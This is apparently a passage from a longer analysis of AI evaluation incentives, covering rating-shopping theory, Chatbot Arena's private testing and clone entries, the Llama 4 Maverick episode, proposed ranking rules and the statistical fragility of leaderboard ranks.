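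Public AI leaderboards fit this pattern. They don't need the labs' permission, and they report scores to the nearest point or tenth of a percent, so if they hide differences, they do so through noisy measurement or a poor choice of questions. The theory applies better to evaluators that need a lab's cooperation, such as those that test models before release. A lab might allow a public statement that its model met a standard but refuse to allow a detailed score, and an evaluator with honest motives might accept those terms because the alternative is no test.

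### Choosing which rating to show

Competition between raters can make published ratings worse when sellers choose which ones buyers see. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument about credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, every rating agency is honest and makes only random errors. A company selling an asset collects several ratings and shows investors only the best one, and the investors don't allow for this selection. If the asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so the company gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about a complicated asset, so the best of several honest ratings is on average much too high.

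Inflated ratings can still separate good products from bad if they all rise by about the same amount, as when every seller shows the best of three ratings. The ranking becomes less reliable when some sellers have more ratings to choose from than others. Suppose two products are equally good, and each rating adds an independent random error of the same typical size. If one seller shows the best of three ratings and the other has only one, the first seller shows the higher rating three times in four, since each of the four ratings is equally likely to be the highest.

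AI models are complicated products in this sense, because honest tests of coding, conversation and science often rank different models first. A lab chooses which results to put in its launch announcement, but it can't choose which scores an independent leaderboard publishes for a public model, where buyers can also find the scores that the lab left out. Shopping should therefore distort announcements and private tests more than rankings of public models. The raters in this theory never decide to hide anything, so a misleading set of scores is not evidence that they intended to mislead.

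This also explains why economists disagree about competition between evaluators. In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) found that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers (the companies selling the assets) can choose to buy only the more favourable rating. A new AI evaluator helps buyers if it publishes every result, but may mislead them if labs can withhold the results they dislike.

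### Fees now against reputation later

In their model, Bolton and colleagues also let agencies lie by understating the risk of an investment to win the issuer's business, but an agency loses future income if investors catch it. They found that agencies inflate ratings more when a larger share of investors take ratings at face value, and when agencies expect to lose less income from a damaged reputation. Bolton and colleagues expect both conditions in a boom.

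In the simplest case, the agency compares the extra income from a favour with the chance of exposure multiplied by what exposure would cost. If a platform would keep a customer worth $5 million by delaying an unwelcome change of method, and a scandal would cost it $200 million in future profits, the favour is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. The threat of scandal therefore deters subtle favours less than blatant ones, which are more likely to be exposed.

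Errors in AI rankings show up faster than errors in credit ratings, but less publicly. If a top-rated bond defaults, everyone can see the rating was wrong, but that usually takes years. A model with an inflated rank disappoints its users within days, but each user learns only about their own tasks, and no public event shows that the rank was wrong. Because users try models often, a badly wrong rating is easier to catch, but this doesn't help much if third and fourth place are swapped, since nobody could notice that from experience.

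Bolton and colleagues propose making issuers pay before they learn the rating and requiring agencies to disclose every rating they produce. Pollrich and Strausz's model gives a reason to combine these measures, because a profit-seeking certifier reveals less when a regulator imposes flat fees but lets it choose what to reveal. Their model assumes that the certifier never lies, so it doesn't account for the possibility that flat fees make certifiers more honest. Arena's volume-based charges likewise remove a direct reward for good scores without guaranteeing an informative public ranking.

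Reputation can also give an evaluator a reason to separate systems. Labs value a high rank because buyers and investors believe it reflects quality. If everyone knew that a ranking was mostly chance, first place would be worth little, and the platform would lose much of the attention that brings it voters and customers. The certifier in Lizzeri's model avoids this problem because buyers penalize sellers who lack its certificate. A leaderboard that ranks every system for free can't rely on that penalty, since no lab goes unranked.

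The labs' demand for detailed private tests gives an evaluator another strong reason to measure well, but a weaker reason to publish everything it measures. A platform could sell precise reports privately and publish a vaguer ranking, and free public detail might even compete with the paid reports. The pressure to measure well is strongest when the ranking and the reports use the same data, because poor-quality votes would then make the paid reports less accurate too.

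### Do users leave rankings they distrust?

The threat to reputation works only if users notice a poor ranking and stop relying on it. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists, recruited through the University of Waterloo, about how they choose language models. All eight doubted that leaderboards were reliable but, according to the paper, still used them as rough guides to narrow the choice before testing models themselves.

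This suggests that distrust doesn't drive users away, but the detailed counts weaken the finding. Five of the eight researchers had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to filter candidates, so most of the group had not been in the habit of using them. Leaderboards also had little influence on their choices, since seven chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on their own trials.

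The three who worked on language processing gave a different reason to keep looking. They said reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the best current models, so they need to know which models other people regard as the best. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that a leaderboard is valuable more as a shared reference point than for its accuracy. If they are right, a platform could keep its audience after losing its credibility, at least until a rival became the usual reference.

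All eight preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, partly because votes on real users' requests are easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. Some also asked for confidence intervals to tell real differences from noise. An evaluator that reported ties honestly might therefore please its informed users, even if it disappointed those who wanted a winner.

The eight people interviewed were students and postdoctoral researchers, so they can't represent the companies that spend heavily on AI models. The interviews also relied on people's own accounts of what they did, given at a single point in time. One participant mentioned Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4, so at least one user had heard about that controversy. To find out whether such news reduces a platform's audience, researchers would have to track visits, votes and model choices before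 and after it.

### Does a changing leader bring in business?

An evaluator might also gain when the top ranks change often. Each new leader gives journalists a story, visitors a reason to return, and the displaced lab a reason to test again. If so, noisy scores would benefit the evaluator, because chance alone can put a different model first.

Labs might also prefer some noise in the scores. If buyers know that two models are equally good, the labs have to compete on price. A random gap in the scores makes one model look better and lets its maker charge more. A lab that expected to benefit from these gaps about as often as its rival might prefer them to an accurate tie.

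Noise could put the wrong model first. If two neighbouring models near the top of Arena were about 3 points apart and had 10,000 votes each, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and the weaker model would appear ahead a little more than a quarter of the time. But more votes make the order steadier, so noise can't keep producing new leaders from the same set of models. New releases do produce new leaders, and labs release models so often that a platform hardly needs random errors to keep its ranking interesting.

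The evidence that changes of leader increase visits or testing is indirect. Traders' bets on Arena's rankings show that people care who is first, but not that they visit more when the leader changes. Some of the interviews are evidence against this effect. One participant described a cycle in which each new model excites everyone and then disappoints them, and several waited weeks or months before trying a new top model. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that rapid releases may be reducing the trust that leaderboards need.

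An analyst could use a platform's own records to settle whether it gains by hiding differences. They could compare visits and paid tests after the top-ranked system changed, separating cases where the new leader was clearly better from cases where the gap was within the margin of error. If the close cases brought as much business as the clear ones, the platform would have little commercial reason to reduce the noise in its scores.

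### Two models of AI evaluation

Two works from 2026 build these incentives into models of AI evaluation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias, and random noise that grows as the benchmark loses validity. In the paper's capture proposition, a lab can influence the bias by putting effort into persuading the benchmark's designers to give more weight to questions that suit its model. The lab has more reason to do this when more depends on the score and when the designers are easier to influence.

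Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding and conversation. One lab's model scores 90 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another's scores 60 and 90, so both average 75. If the first lab gets the coding weight raised to 60%, its model leads by 78 to 72. Esposito and Zhang note that designers can produce the same effect without changing the weights, by choosing which questions to include.

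The proposition follows almost directly from the assumption that influence works and labs benefit from high scores. It also differs from the claim that evaluators profit from hiding differences. In the example, the lab gains and the benchmark separates the two models more sharply than before, but for a bad reason. Esposito and Zhang don't model any payment to the evaluator in return.

Another of their propositions applies more directly to evaluators. A benchmark's owner pays the full cost of keeping it valid but collects only part of the benefit, because buyers, regulators and researchers can use the scores without paying. If better questions would cost $2 million and save users $10 million, but the owner could earn only $1 million from them, it won't write them. The benchmark then stops separating the best models, even though nobody wanted that result. An evaluator may therefore save money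 by skipping a repair, even if it gains nothing from the resulting confusion.

Esposito and Zhang support their assumption that hard questions become ever more expensive to write with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The premium over ordinary professional pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that expert judgment is scarce, though micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it supplies the experts. The data don't show whether labs influence benchmarks or whether evaluators neglect them.

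*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, funders, a regulator and the press. Each developer has a true level of ability in six areas, such as coding and safety. Published scores influence which developer customers choose, but customers' satisfaction depends on the developer's true abilities. The developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules in one version of the simulation and are played by large language models (LLMs) in the other.

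The researchers then made the evaluator a company that sells services to the developers it scores. Developers could pay to submit several entries and keep the best score, and paying customers got early information about how new benchmarks would weigh different abilities. Some developers also had extra money from a parent company. The researchers introduced all these changes together, so the results can't show which one mattered.

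They ran the LLM version twice with the paid evaluator and twice without, using matched starting conditions. With the evaluator, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one pair of runs and 0.008 in the other, which are small changes in a model where abilities start between about 0.08 and 0.55. Market concentration, which reaches 1 when a single firm has the whole market, fell by 0.029 on average with the evaluator in the LLM runs but rose by 0.041 in 30 runs under fixed rules. Chance alone would produce a result as large as that rise about one time in five.

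Two pairs of runs are too few to establish much. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from about −0.010 to +0.029, so the true average effect could be zero or slightly negative. For concentration, the interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.10. The rise found under fixed rules falls well within that range, so the change of sign may be due to chance. Dave and colleagues call the difference suggestive and say that neither effect is established. They also chose settings that would make an effect easier to see, including removing a delay in reporting scores.

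Even if the gap reliably widened, that would not prove that the scores had stopped separating developers. If every published score rose by 0.01 while satisfaction stayed the same, the gap would widen but the ranking would not change. The researchers also impose the new business model on the simulated evaluator, so it never decides to blur its scores. The simulation has no rival evaluators and no way for this one to lose its reputation, so more runs of the same version could not show whether those pressures would outweigh the fees.

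## How do private tests and extra entries distort an arena's ranking?

Like the developers in that simulation, labs on Arena can try several versions of a model and publicise the best score. They can do this in pre-release tests, where a model appears in battles under a code name and only its maker learns the result. They can also enter several nearly identical models on the public leaderboard. Extra attempts help a lab find its best model, but they also give it more chances of a lucky score.

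### An outside audit of Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* combines records of 2 million battles with past copies of the leaderboard, and covers 243 models from 42 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a lab whose models compete on Arena, so they had both a stake in the ranking and inside knowledge of how Arena treats labs.

Arena's public records leave out private tests. To find them, the researchers ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 battles and asked the models who had trained them. They linked 27 code-named models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their makers, and some that identified themselves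 as ChatGPT belonged to Arena's own research on routing. The Logic notes that Cohere Labs corrected its figures for Google after publication.

The researchers say that Arena favoured large labs under a policy it had never stated. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for labs such as OpenAI or xAI. The audit also counted more for Cohere (six) than for OpenAI (three) or xAI (one). But Arena left Meta, which had 43, out of its comparison, and Cohere says it began private testing only for this research.

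Arena also promised that a future policy would say explicitly that all labs may test several versions, which suggests that the 2024 rules left this unclear. Even a rule that applies to everyone mainly benefits the labs that know about it and have many versions to test, and the audit found no private models from academic labs. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

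### How much luck adds to a score

A lab that publicises the best of several scores benefits from luck, as does a company that shops for credit ratings. If the lab tests 20 equally strong versions, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors above their true strength. The study uses a common approximation, √(2 ln N) for N versions, which gives 2.45 for 20 versions and overstates the effect by about a third.

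When opponents are about equally strong, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The table applies this to different numbers of equally strong versions.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Common approximation | Average excess in points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 3.6 |
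| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 11.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 14.3 |

For 50 versions, the study's approximation puts the excess from luck alone at 17.7 points, while Arena's own simulation put it at about 11. The exact figure lies between these estimates, which differ by only a few points. Among the top 20 models in March 2026, neighbours were about 3 points apart on average, so a 12-point error would move a model about four places.

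The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the real site. The copies finished with 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the researchers had left them out. The current version of the study includes them, at roughly 20 points either side of each score. With intervals that wide, two identical models would finish at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Arena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but this also supports the researchers' argument, because the noise was enough to put four models between two copies of the same one.

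### Choosing a better version

In practice, the versions a lab tests differ in strength, and testing helps the lab find a strong one. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure the study uses as an example. If each version gets 3,000 votes, measurement error accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. The highest-scoring of 20 versions scores about 39 points above the group's average. About 36 of those points come from real strength and fewer than 4 from luck.

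Much of the dispute between Arena and its critics was about this distinction. Arena says the study originally claimed a gain of more than 100 points from private testing. The current text gives about 50 points for testing 20 versions, although one of its summaries still gives 100 points for ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that the researchers confused choosing a better model with random error, and that the size of the gain depended on the spread of strengths they chose. Both objections are sound. At that number of votes, most of a 50-point gain would come from real differences between the versions.

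The researchers found some evidence of such differences on the site. They entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They report scores of 1,097 and 1,059, which they call the extreme ends of the results, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though choosing extreme results weakens the evidence.

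Arena argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help labs find their best model. This argument is more convincing for someone choosing a model than for an investor comparing labs. The version that wins a fair test is the one voters prefer, which helps someone choosing a model (whether voters prefer better models is a separate question). But in one of the study's simulations, a lab whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger lab by testing many versions while its rival submits only one. The ranking of the released models is then correct, but an investor could wrongly conclude that the weaker lab builds better models on average.

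Fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck but leave the real gain. How fast the luck disappears depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from the private test. If it keeps 3,000 of them, the best-of-20 excess falls from 11.8 points to about 7 after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000. If Arena discards the private votes and starts again, the excess disappears at once, although the new rating is noisy until enough votes arrive. Hays and colleagues likewise point out that private testing gives labs no lucky advantage if the public score uses only fresh data.

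### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena's leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that this score put it in second place. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that had earned the score. LMArena then accused Meta of misinterpreting its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

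LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

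Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing specifically forbade customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it tries out many versions of its models. But Heise also notes that Meta didn't mention that the results came from a different version than the freely available one.

Luck probably explains little of the fall to 32nd, because the best of 27 equally strong versions would score only about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes each. The high score may have been quite accurate for the experimental model, and if so, more votes would only have confirmed it. The ranking misled people because they thought it applied to the model they could download. An evaluator can prevent this only by checking that the model it tested is the one the lab releases.

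### Unequal shares of data

Private tests also give labs data they can train on. A lab that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send the model. According to the study, labs whose models run elsewhere could request only 20% of their models' data. When the researchers entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

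The researchers estimate, from the number of battles each lab's models appeared in, that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena replied that the correct share for open models was 40.9%, because the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The study counts those models as open-weight. Its two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as open.

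The study also reports that on some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of the battles, while Reka's model never exceeded 3.3%. These are the highest daily rates in small samples, typically of about 150 battles, so they are biased upward in the same way as the best of many test scores. The OpenAI figure comes from 28 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was new, and is based on 34 battles out of 100. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. The policy may be sensible for a free website, but it gives the most data to the labs that are already ahead.

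To find out whether the data is useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their mix of training examples. They then had GPT-4o judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
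|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the gain reported in the study's summary, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a machine judge, so its results are not reliable evidence about live votes. The researchers replied that its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation was measured on models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt. The experiment makes it plausible that Arena data helps a lab climb Arena's ranking, but the size of the gain among real voters is unknown. It also doesn't show that any lab trained its models this way.

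Arena's new prompts don't fully prevent this kind of preparation, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A lab with one month's prompts therefore has a modest advantage in preparing for the next month's.

### Models that disappear

Arena has to retire old models to make room for new ones. The study counts 205 of the 243 models as nearly inactive in March and April 2025, averaging 10 or fewer battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The study describes all 205 as silently retired, but its breakdown by licence type implies that some were on the official list and that about 167 had disappeared without notice. Roughly 88% of the open models were inactive, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones.

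Retiring models can distort the order because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired early gets little credit for it. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task, with one kind gradually replacing the other. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed, even though the models' strengths on each task stayed the same.

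Arena's reweighting can't correct this because it can't add missing votes. The researchers also warn that if too few models have opponents in common, the Bradley–Terry fit can't place them reliably on one scale. They demonstrate this with seven simulated models but don't show that it has happened on Arena. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the count of inactive models and promised to mark retired models and explain its decisions more clearly.

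### What Arena changed

The study made five recommendations. By the time Arena updated its policy on 30 April 2026, it had adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy on 30 April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every private score and forbid withdrawals | The lab alone receives the results, and may withdraw the model during testing | No |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time per lab | Labs may test several versions if capacity allows | No |
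| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are outdated or unavailable, with no quotas | No |
| Show the pairs whose order is most uncertain more often | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for new and leading ones | No |
| Publish a full list of retired models | A public list records every model retired from battles | Yes |

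Arena also made changes that were not among the five. If a lab tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena marks the public score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only when a lab tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every private test but doesn't say how many votes are enough or whether Arena discards the earlier ones. The score may therefore still partly reflect luck, although the label warns readers of this.

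Other rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A lab can list a model shortly before its general release if it confirms in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the versions differ or if the public release doesn't follow within two weeks. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept second place with a model it didn't intend to release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later wording of the policy, limits the leaderboard to models available to the public worldwide. It still lets labs test several versions and sets no limit on the number.

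### Extra copies on the public leaderboard

Even without private tests, labs can benefit from luck by publicly entering copies of a model. Hays and colleagues analyse this case under assumptions that favour Arena. They assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so any distortion comes from the limited number of votes. They also assume that a lab wants first place on the leaderboards it cares about, such as those for open models or cheap ones, so only its best entry on each matters.

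A copy, or clone, affects the ranking in two ways. Hays and colleagues call one the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own votes and therefore another chance of a lucky score. The other is the new-competitor effect. A copy is matched against existing models, which changes their win records and can raise or lower their ratings. This effect can help or hurt the lab that entered the copy, but it shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow.

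Their main theorem applies when a model has a real chance, but no certainty, of ranking first on leaderboards that matter to the lab that made it. With enough models and enough votes per pair of models, the lab always gains on average by entering another copy. More votes don't remove this incentive while the winner is uncertain, but they make the winner more certain, so fewer models meet the theorem's condition.

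Extra entries raise a lab's chance of coming first even when all the models are equally good. Suppose ten labs enter one model each, so each has a 10% chance. If one lab enters five copies, there are 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%, while each other lab's falls to about 7%. If every lab enters five copies, each is back at 10%, but the arena now has 50 entries instead of 10. If the total number of votes stays the same, each entry gets a fifth as many. The standard error of each rating then more than doubles, which would make real differences between models harder to detect.

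Hays and colleagues estimated how much extra copies of a model would raise its rank on Arena. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, then simulated votes with one to five extra copies of each model. A single copy lifted some models by seven places or more, and each additional copy added a slightly smaller gain.

The gains from copying were largest on the specialised leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where the average pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Models in the middle of a tight cluster gained most, because a small change in score moved them past many rivals. The best models gained little, partly because they had little room to rise.

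The simulations show what labs could gain by entering copies, but they don't measure how many labs do so. Arena would also struggle to detect copies, because it can't inspect the weights of proprietary models and a lab could disguise a copy with small changes.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that removes most of the gain without identifying any copies. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it has four steps:

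1. Each lab ranks its own models, including any copies, before seeing the votes.
2. The arena collects votes and estimates a score for every model in the usual way.
3. It lowers the score of any model that did better than one its own lab had ranked above it, so that each model ends up with the lowest score among itself and those the lab placed higher.
4. It ranks all the models by their corrected scores.

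Suppose a lab enters two copies of a model whose true strength is 1,500 points, and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1,490 and B scores 1,510, the rule lowers B's score to 1,490. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,490, neither score changes. In both cases the lab's best score is A's, the same as if it had entered only A. Under the present system, its best score would have been 1,510 both times. The second copy no longer helps because the lab has to rank the copies before it knows which will score higher.

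Extra copies can still affect other models' ratings by competing with them. In the simulations, a few models gained up to about two places this way, but the average gain from copies was close to zero. The rule also made the ranking more accurate when labs ranked their models correctly, because it added information that the votes didn't provide. It usually still helped when the labs' rankings contained errors, and the advantage disappeared only when those errors amounted to roughly as many swaps of neighbouring models as there were models on the leaderboard.

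A lab might still misreport the order of its models. Suppose it has a proprietary model with a true strength of 1,455 and an open one with 1,450. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open one could win among open models. If the lab ranks them honestly and the proprietary model happens to score only 1,440, the rule reduces the open model's score to 1,440 too, and the open model could lose first place in its category. The lab can protect the open model by falsely ranking it first.

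Hays and colleagues offer a version that corrects scores separately within each leaderboard. The proprietary model then can't affect the open leaderboard, and a lab that enters each model once does best by being honest. But two models could appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. Another version applies the lab's ranking only where confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from voters overrides it.

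The analysis assumes that all the models arrive together, but on a real arena they arrive every week, so labs could also exploit the rule over time. A lab could enter one copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one did well. To prevent this, an arena would probably have to restrict changes to a lab's ranking once votes had come in. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena doesn't ask labs to rank their own models.

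### Does paid testing give Arena a reason to tolerate this?

The evidence partly supports the claim that the score fails. Private tests and extra copies can move a model several places when scores are close and votes are few. This can mislead users by making equal models look different, which is a separate problem from a score that hides real differences. The error from private tests shrinks as new votes arrive.

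Arena charges for testing by volume, so it probably gains from more private tests. If a lab tested 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, it would use 81,000 votes. A limit of three versions per release would cut that by 89%, to 9,000. A limit of three at a time would reduce Arena's income much less, since the lab could still test all 27 in nine batches. Publishing every private score might also reduce demand, because labs would hesitate to test versions that could embarrass them. Arena has no such financial interest in public copies, which bring in no fees and take votes and computing that it could use for other models.

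It is harder to tell whether this income explains why Arena has not limited private tests or published their scores. Fees for AI Evaluations can't explain how the practice began, because Meta was testing its 27 versions by March 2025 and the service launched in September. Arena had other reasons to welcome unreleased models. It told The Logic that people like trying new systems before they launch. In its 2025 reply, Arena already defended unlimited testing by saying it helps labs find better models, and The Decoder reports that Arena let each lab decide how many versions to test. Arena had no revenue when it replied, although its founders had just incorporated the company and may have expected to sell testing.

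The reforms Arena adopted cost it little or no testing income, but two it rejected, limiting private versions and publishing all their scores, could cost it a lot. A platform would make these choices whether it was protecting its revenue or sincerely believed private testing was useful and fair. Arena's position on limits was the same before and after it began charging, so there is no sign that the fees changed its mind. They may still have made it more expensive for Arena to change its position.

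## Do arena votes track which model is better?

Even if every lab entered each model once and tested nothing in private, Arena would still have to separate models that voters find very similar. In March 2026, its top-ranked model beat the twentieth in 58% of comparisons. By late autumn, only 39 points separated first and twentieth place on its text leaderboard, which means the leader would be expected to win about 56% of votes against the twentieth model.

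| Rank | Lab | Score and 95% interval | Votes | Best and worst possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Google | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 20 | Moonshot | 1,487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |

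The top 20 models form 190 pairs, and the intervals overlap in 101 of them, including every pair of neighbours.

Arena derives the last column from these intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Kalshi's contracts use this rank, which is called Rank (UB). A model's worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Meta's model is in third place but could be first, because no other model's interval lies entirely above its own.

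The number of models tied for first place depends on how a tie is defined. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads (the ranges from best to worst possible rank) overlap. By that rule, eight models share first place, because all eight rank spreads include third. But the leader's score interval starts at 1,516, above the fourth model's, which ends at 1,513. Counting only models whose score intervals overlap the leader's reduces the tie to three.

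Testing the gap between two models directly is more sensitive. If their errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The leader is 15 points ahead of Meta's model, which is more than the margin of √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. It is only 4 points ahead of Google's other model, with a margin of about 11. This test leaves two models tied for first, both from Google. The votes give an investor a fairly clear answer about which lab leads, but don't clearly show a buyer which of Google's two models is better.

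### From shared ranks to a single winner

Arena used to let models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlapped. In July 2025 it began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often, which widened the intervals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) warned that this would produce more ties. On 14 November 2025 Arena removed ties from the rank column by giving each model a unique rank based on its score alone. It now shows the rank spread beside that rank.

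Arena said the new display was easier to interpret and reflected uncertainty more accurately, and thanked users for suggesting it. It announced the change in a blog post, but the changelog entry for that day lists only a new video model.

The rank spread is more informative than a shared rank because it also shows how low a model might belong. The fifteenth model in the autumn table, for example, could be anywhere from 7th to 33rd. This information is lost when people copy only the ranks. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), from a bank's newsletter, gives each model's rank and name without a score or an interval. Arena itself leaves the rank spread out of the main table of its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, which has columns for score, cost and price. It also emphasises the winner, announcing that Gemini 4 Carbon is "7 points above rank 2".

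The lab in first place gains most from a single winner. Journalists, prediction markets and perhaps Arena itself benefit too.

However, the change doesn't fit the theory that Arena profits by hiding differences between its customers. The old rule, which let models with overlapping intervals share first place, would have allowed Meta to advertise its model as joint first in the autumn table. An evaluator trying to please as many labs as possible would have kept the ties. The new display makes close models look more different than the votes can show.

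### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. This check prevents the method from wrongly identifying a ranking as fragile, though it can still miss rankings that are.

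| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4-0125-preview was narrowly ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. The researchers removed two votes, both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a rating. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a strong model a high probability of beating a weak one, so losing to a weak model lowers its rating by up to twice as much as losing to an equal.

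The result mostly confirms that the two models were tied. If a model has 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance typically changes its number of wins by about 50. A lead that depends on two votes, even unusually influential ones, is far smaller than that. A fragile ranking also doesn't prove that voters were careless. Basketball games have an objective winner, yet 17 results out of nearly 110,000 decided which team came first.

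The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench used expert judges and carefully written questions. But it compared only six models, so its top two may also have been further apart, and Huang and colleagues found that the size of this gap affects how easily a ranking changes.

Careless voting can also change a model's rank. Huang and colleagues report that when Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also discards many repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. These filters reduce noise, but they can't separate models that careful voters like equally.

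Voters often say they can't choose. Removing these ties from Arena's text leaderboard leaves the top models with about a quarter fewer votes and widens the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36. But the leader's margin of error also grows, from 10 points to 13, so the separation barely improves. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* instead treats a tie as a separate outcome, which fits the observed votes significantly better than existing methods.

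### Style and other influences on votes

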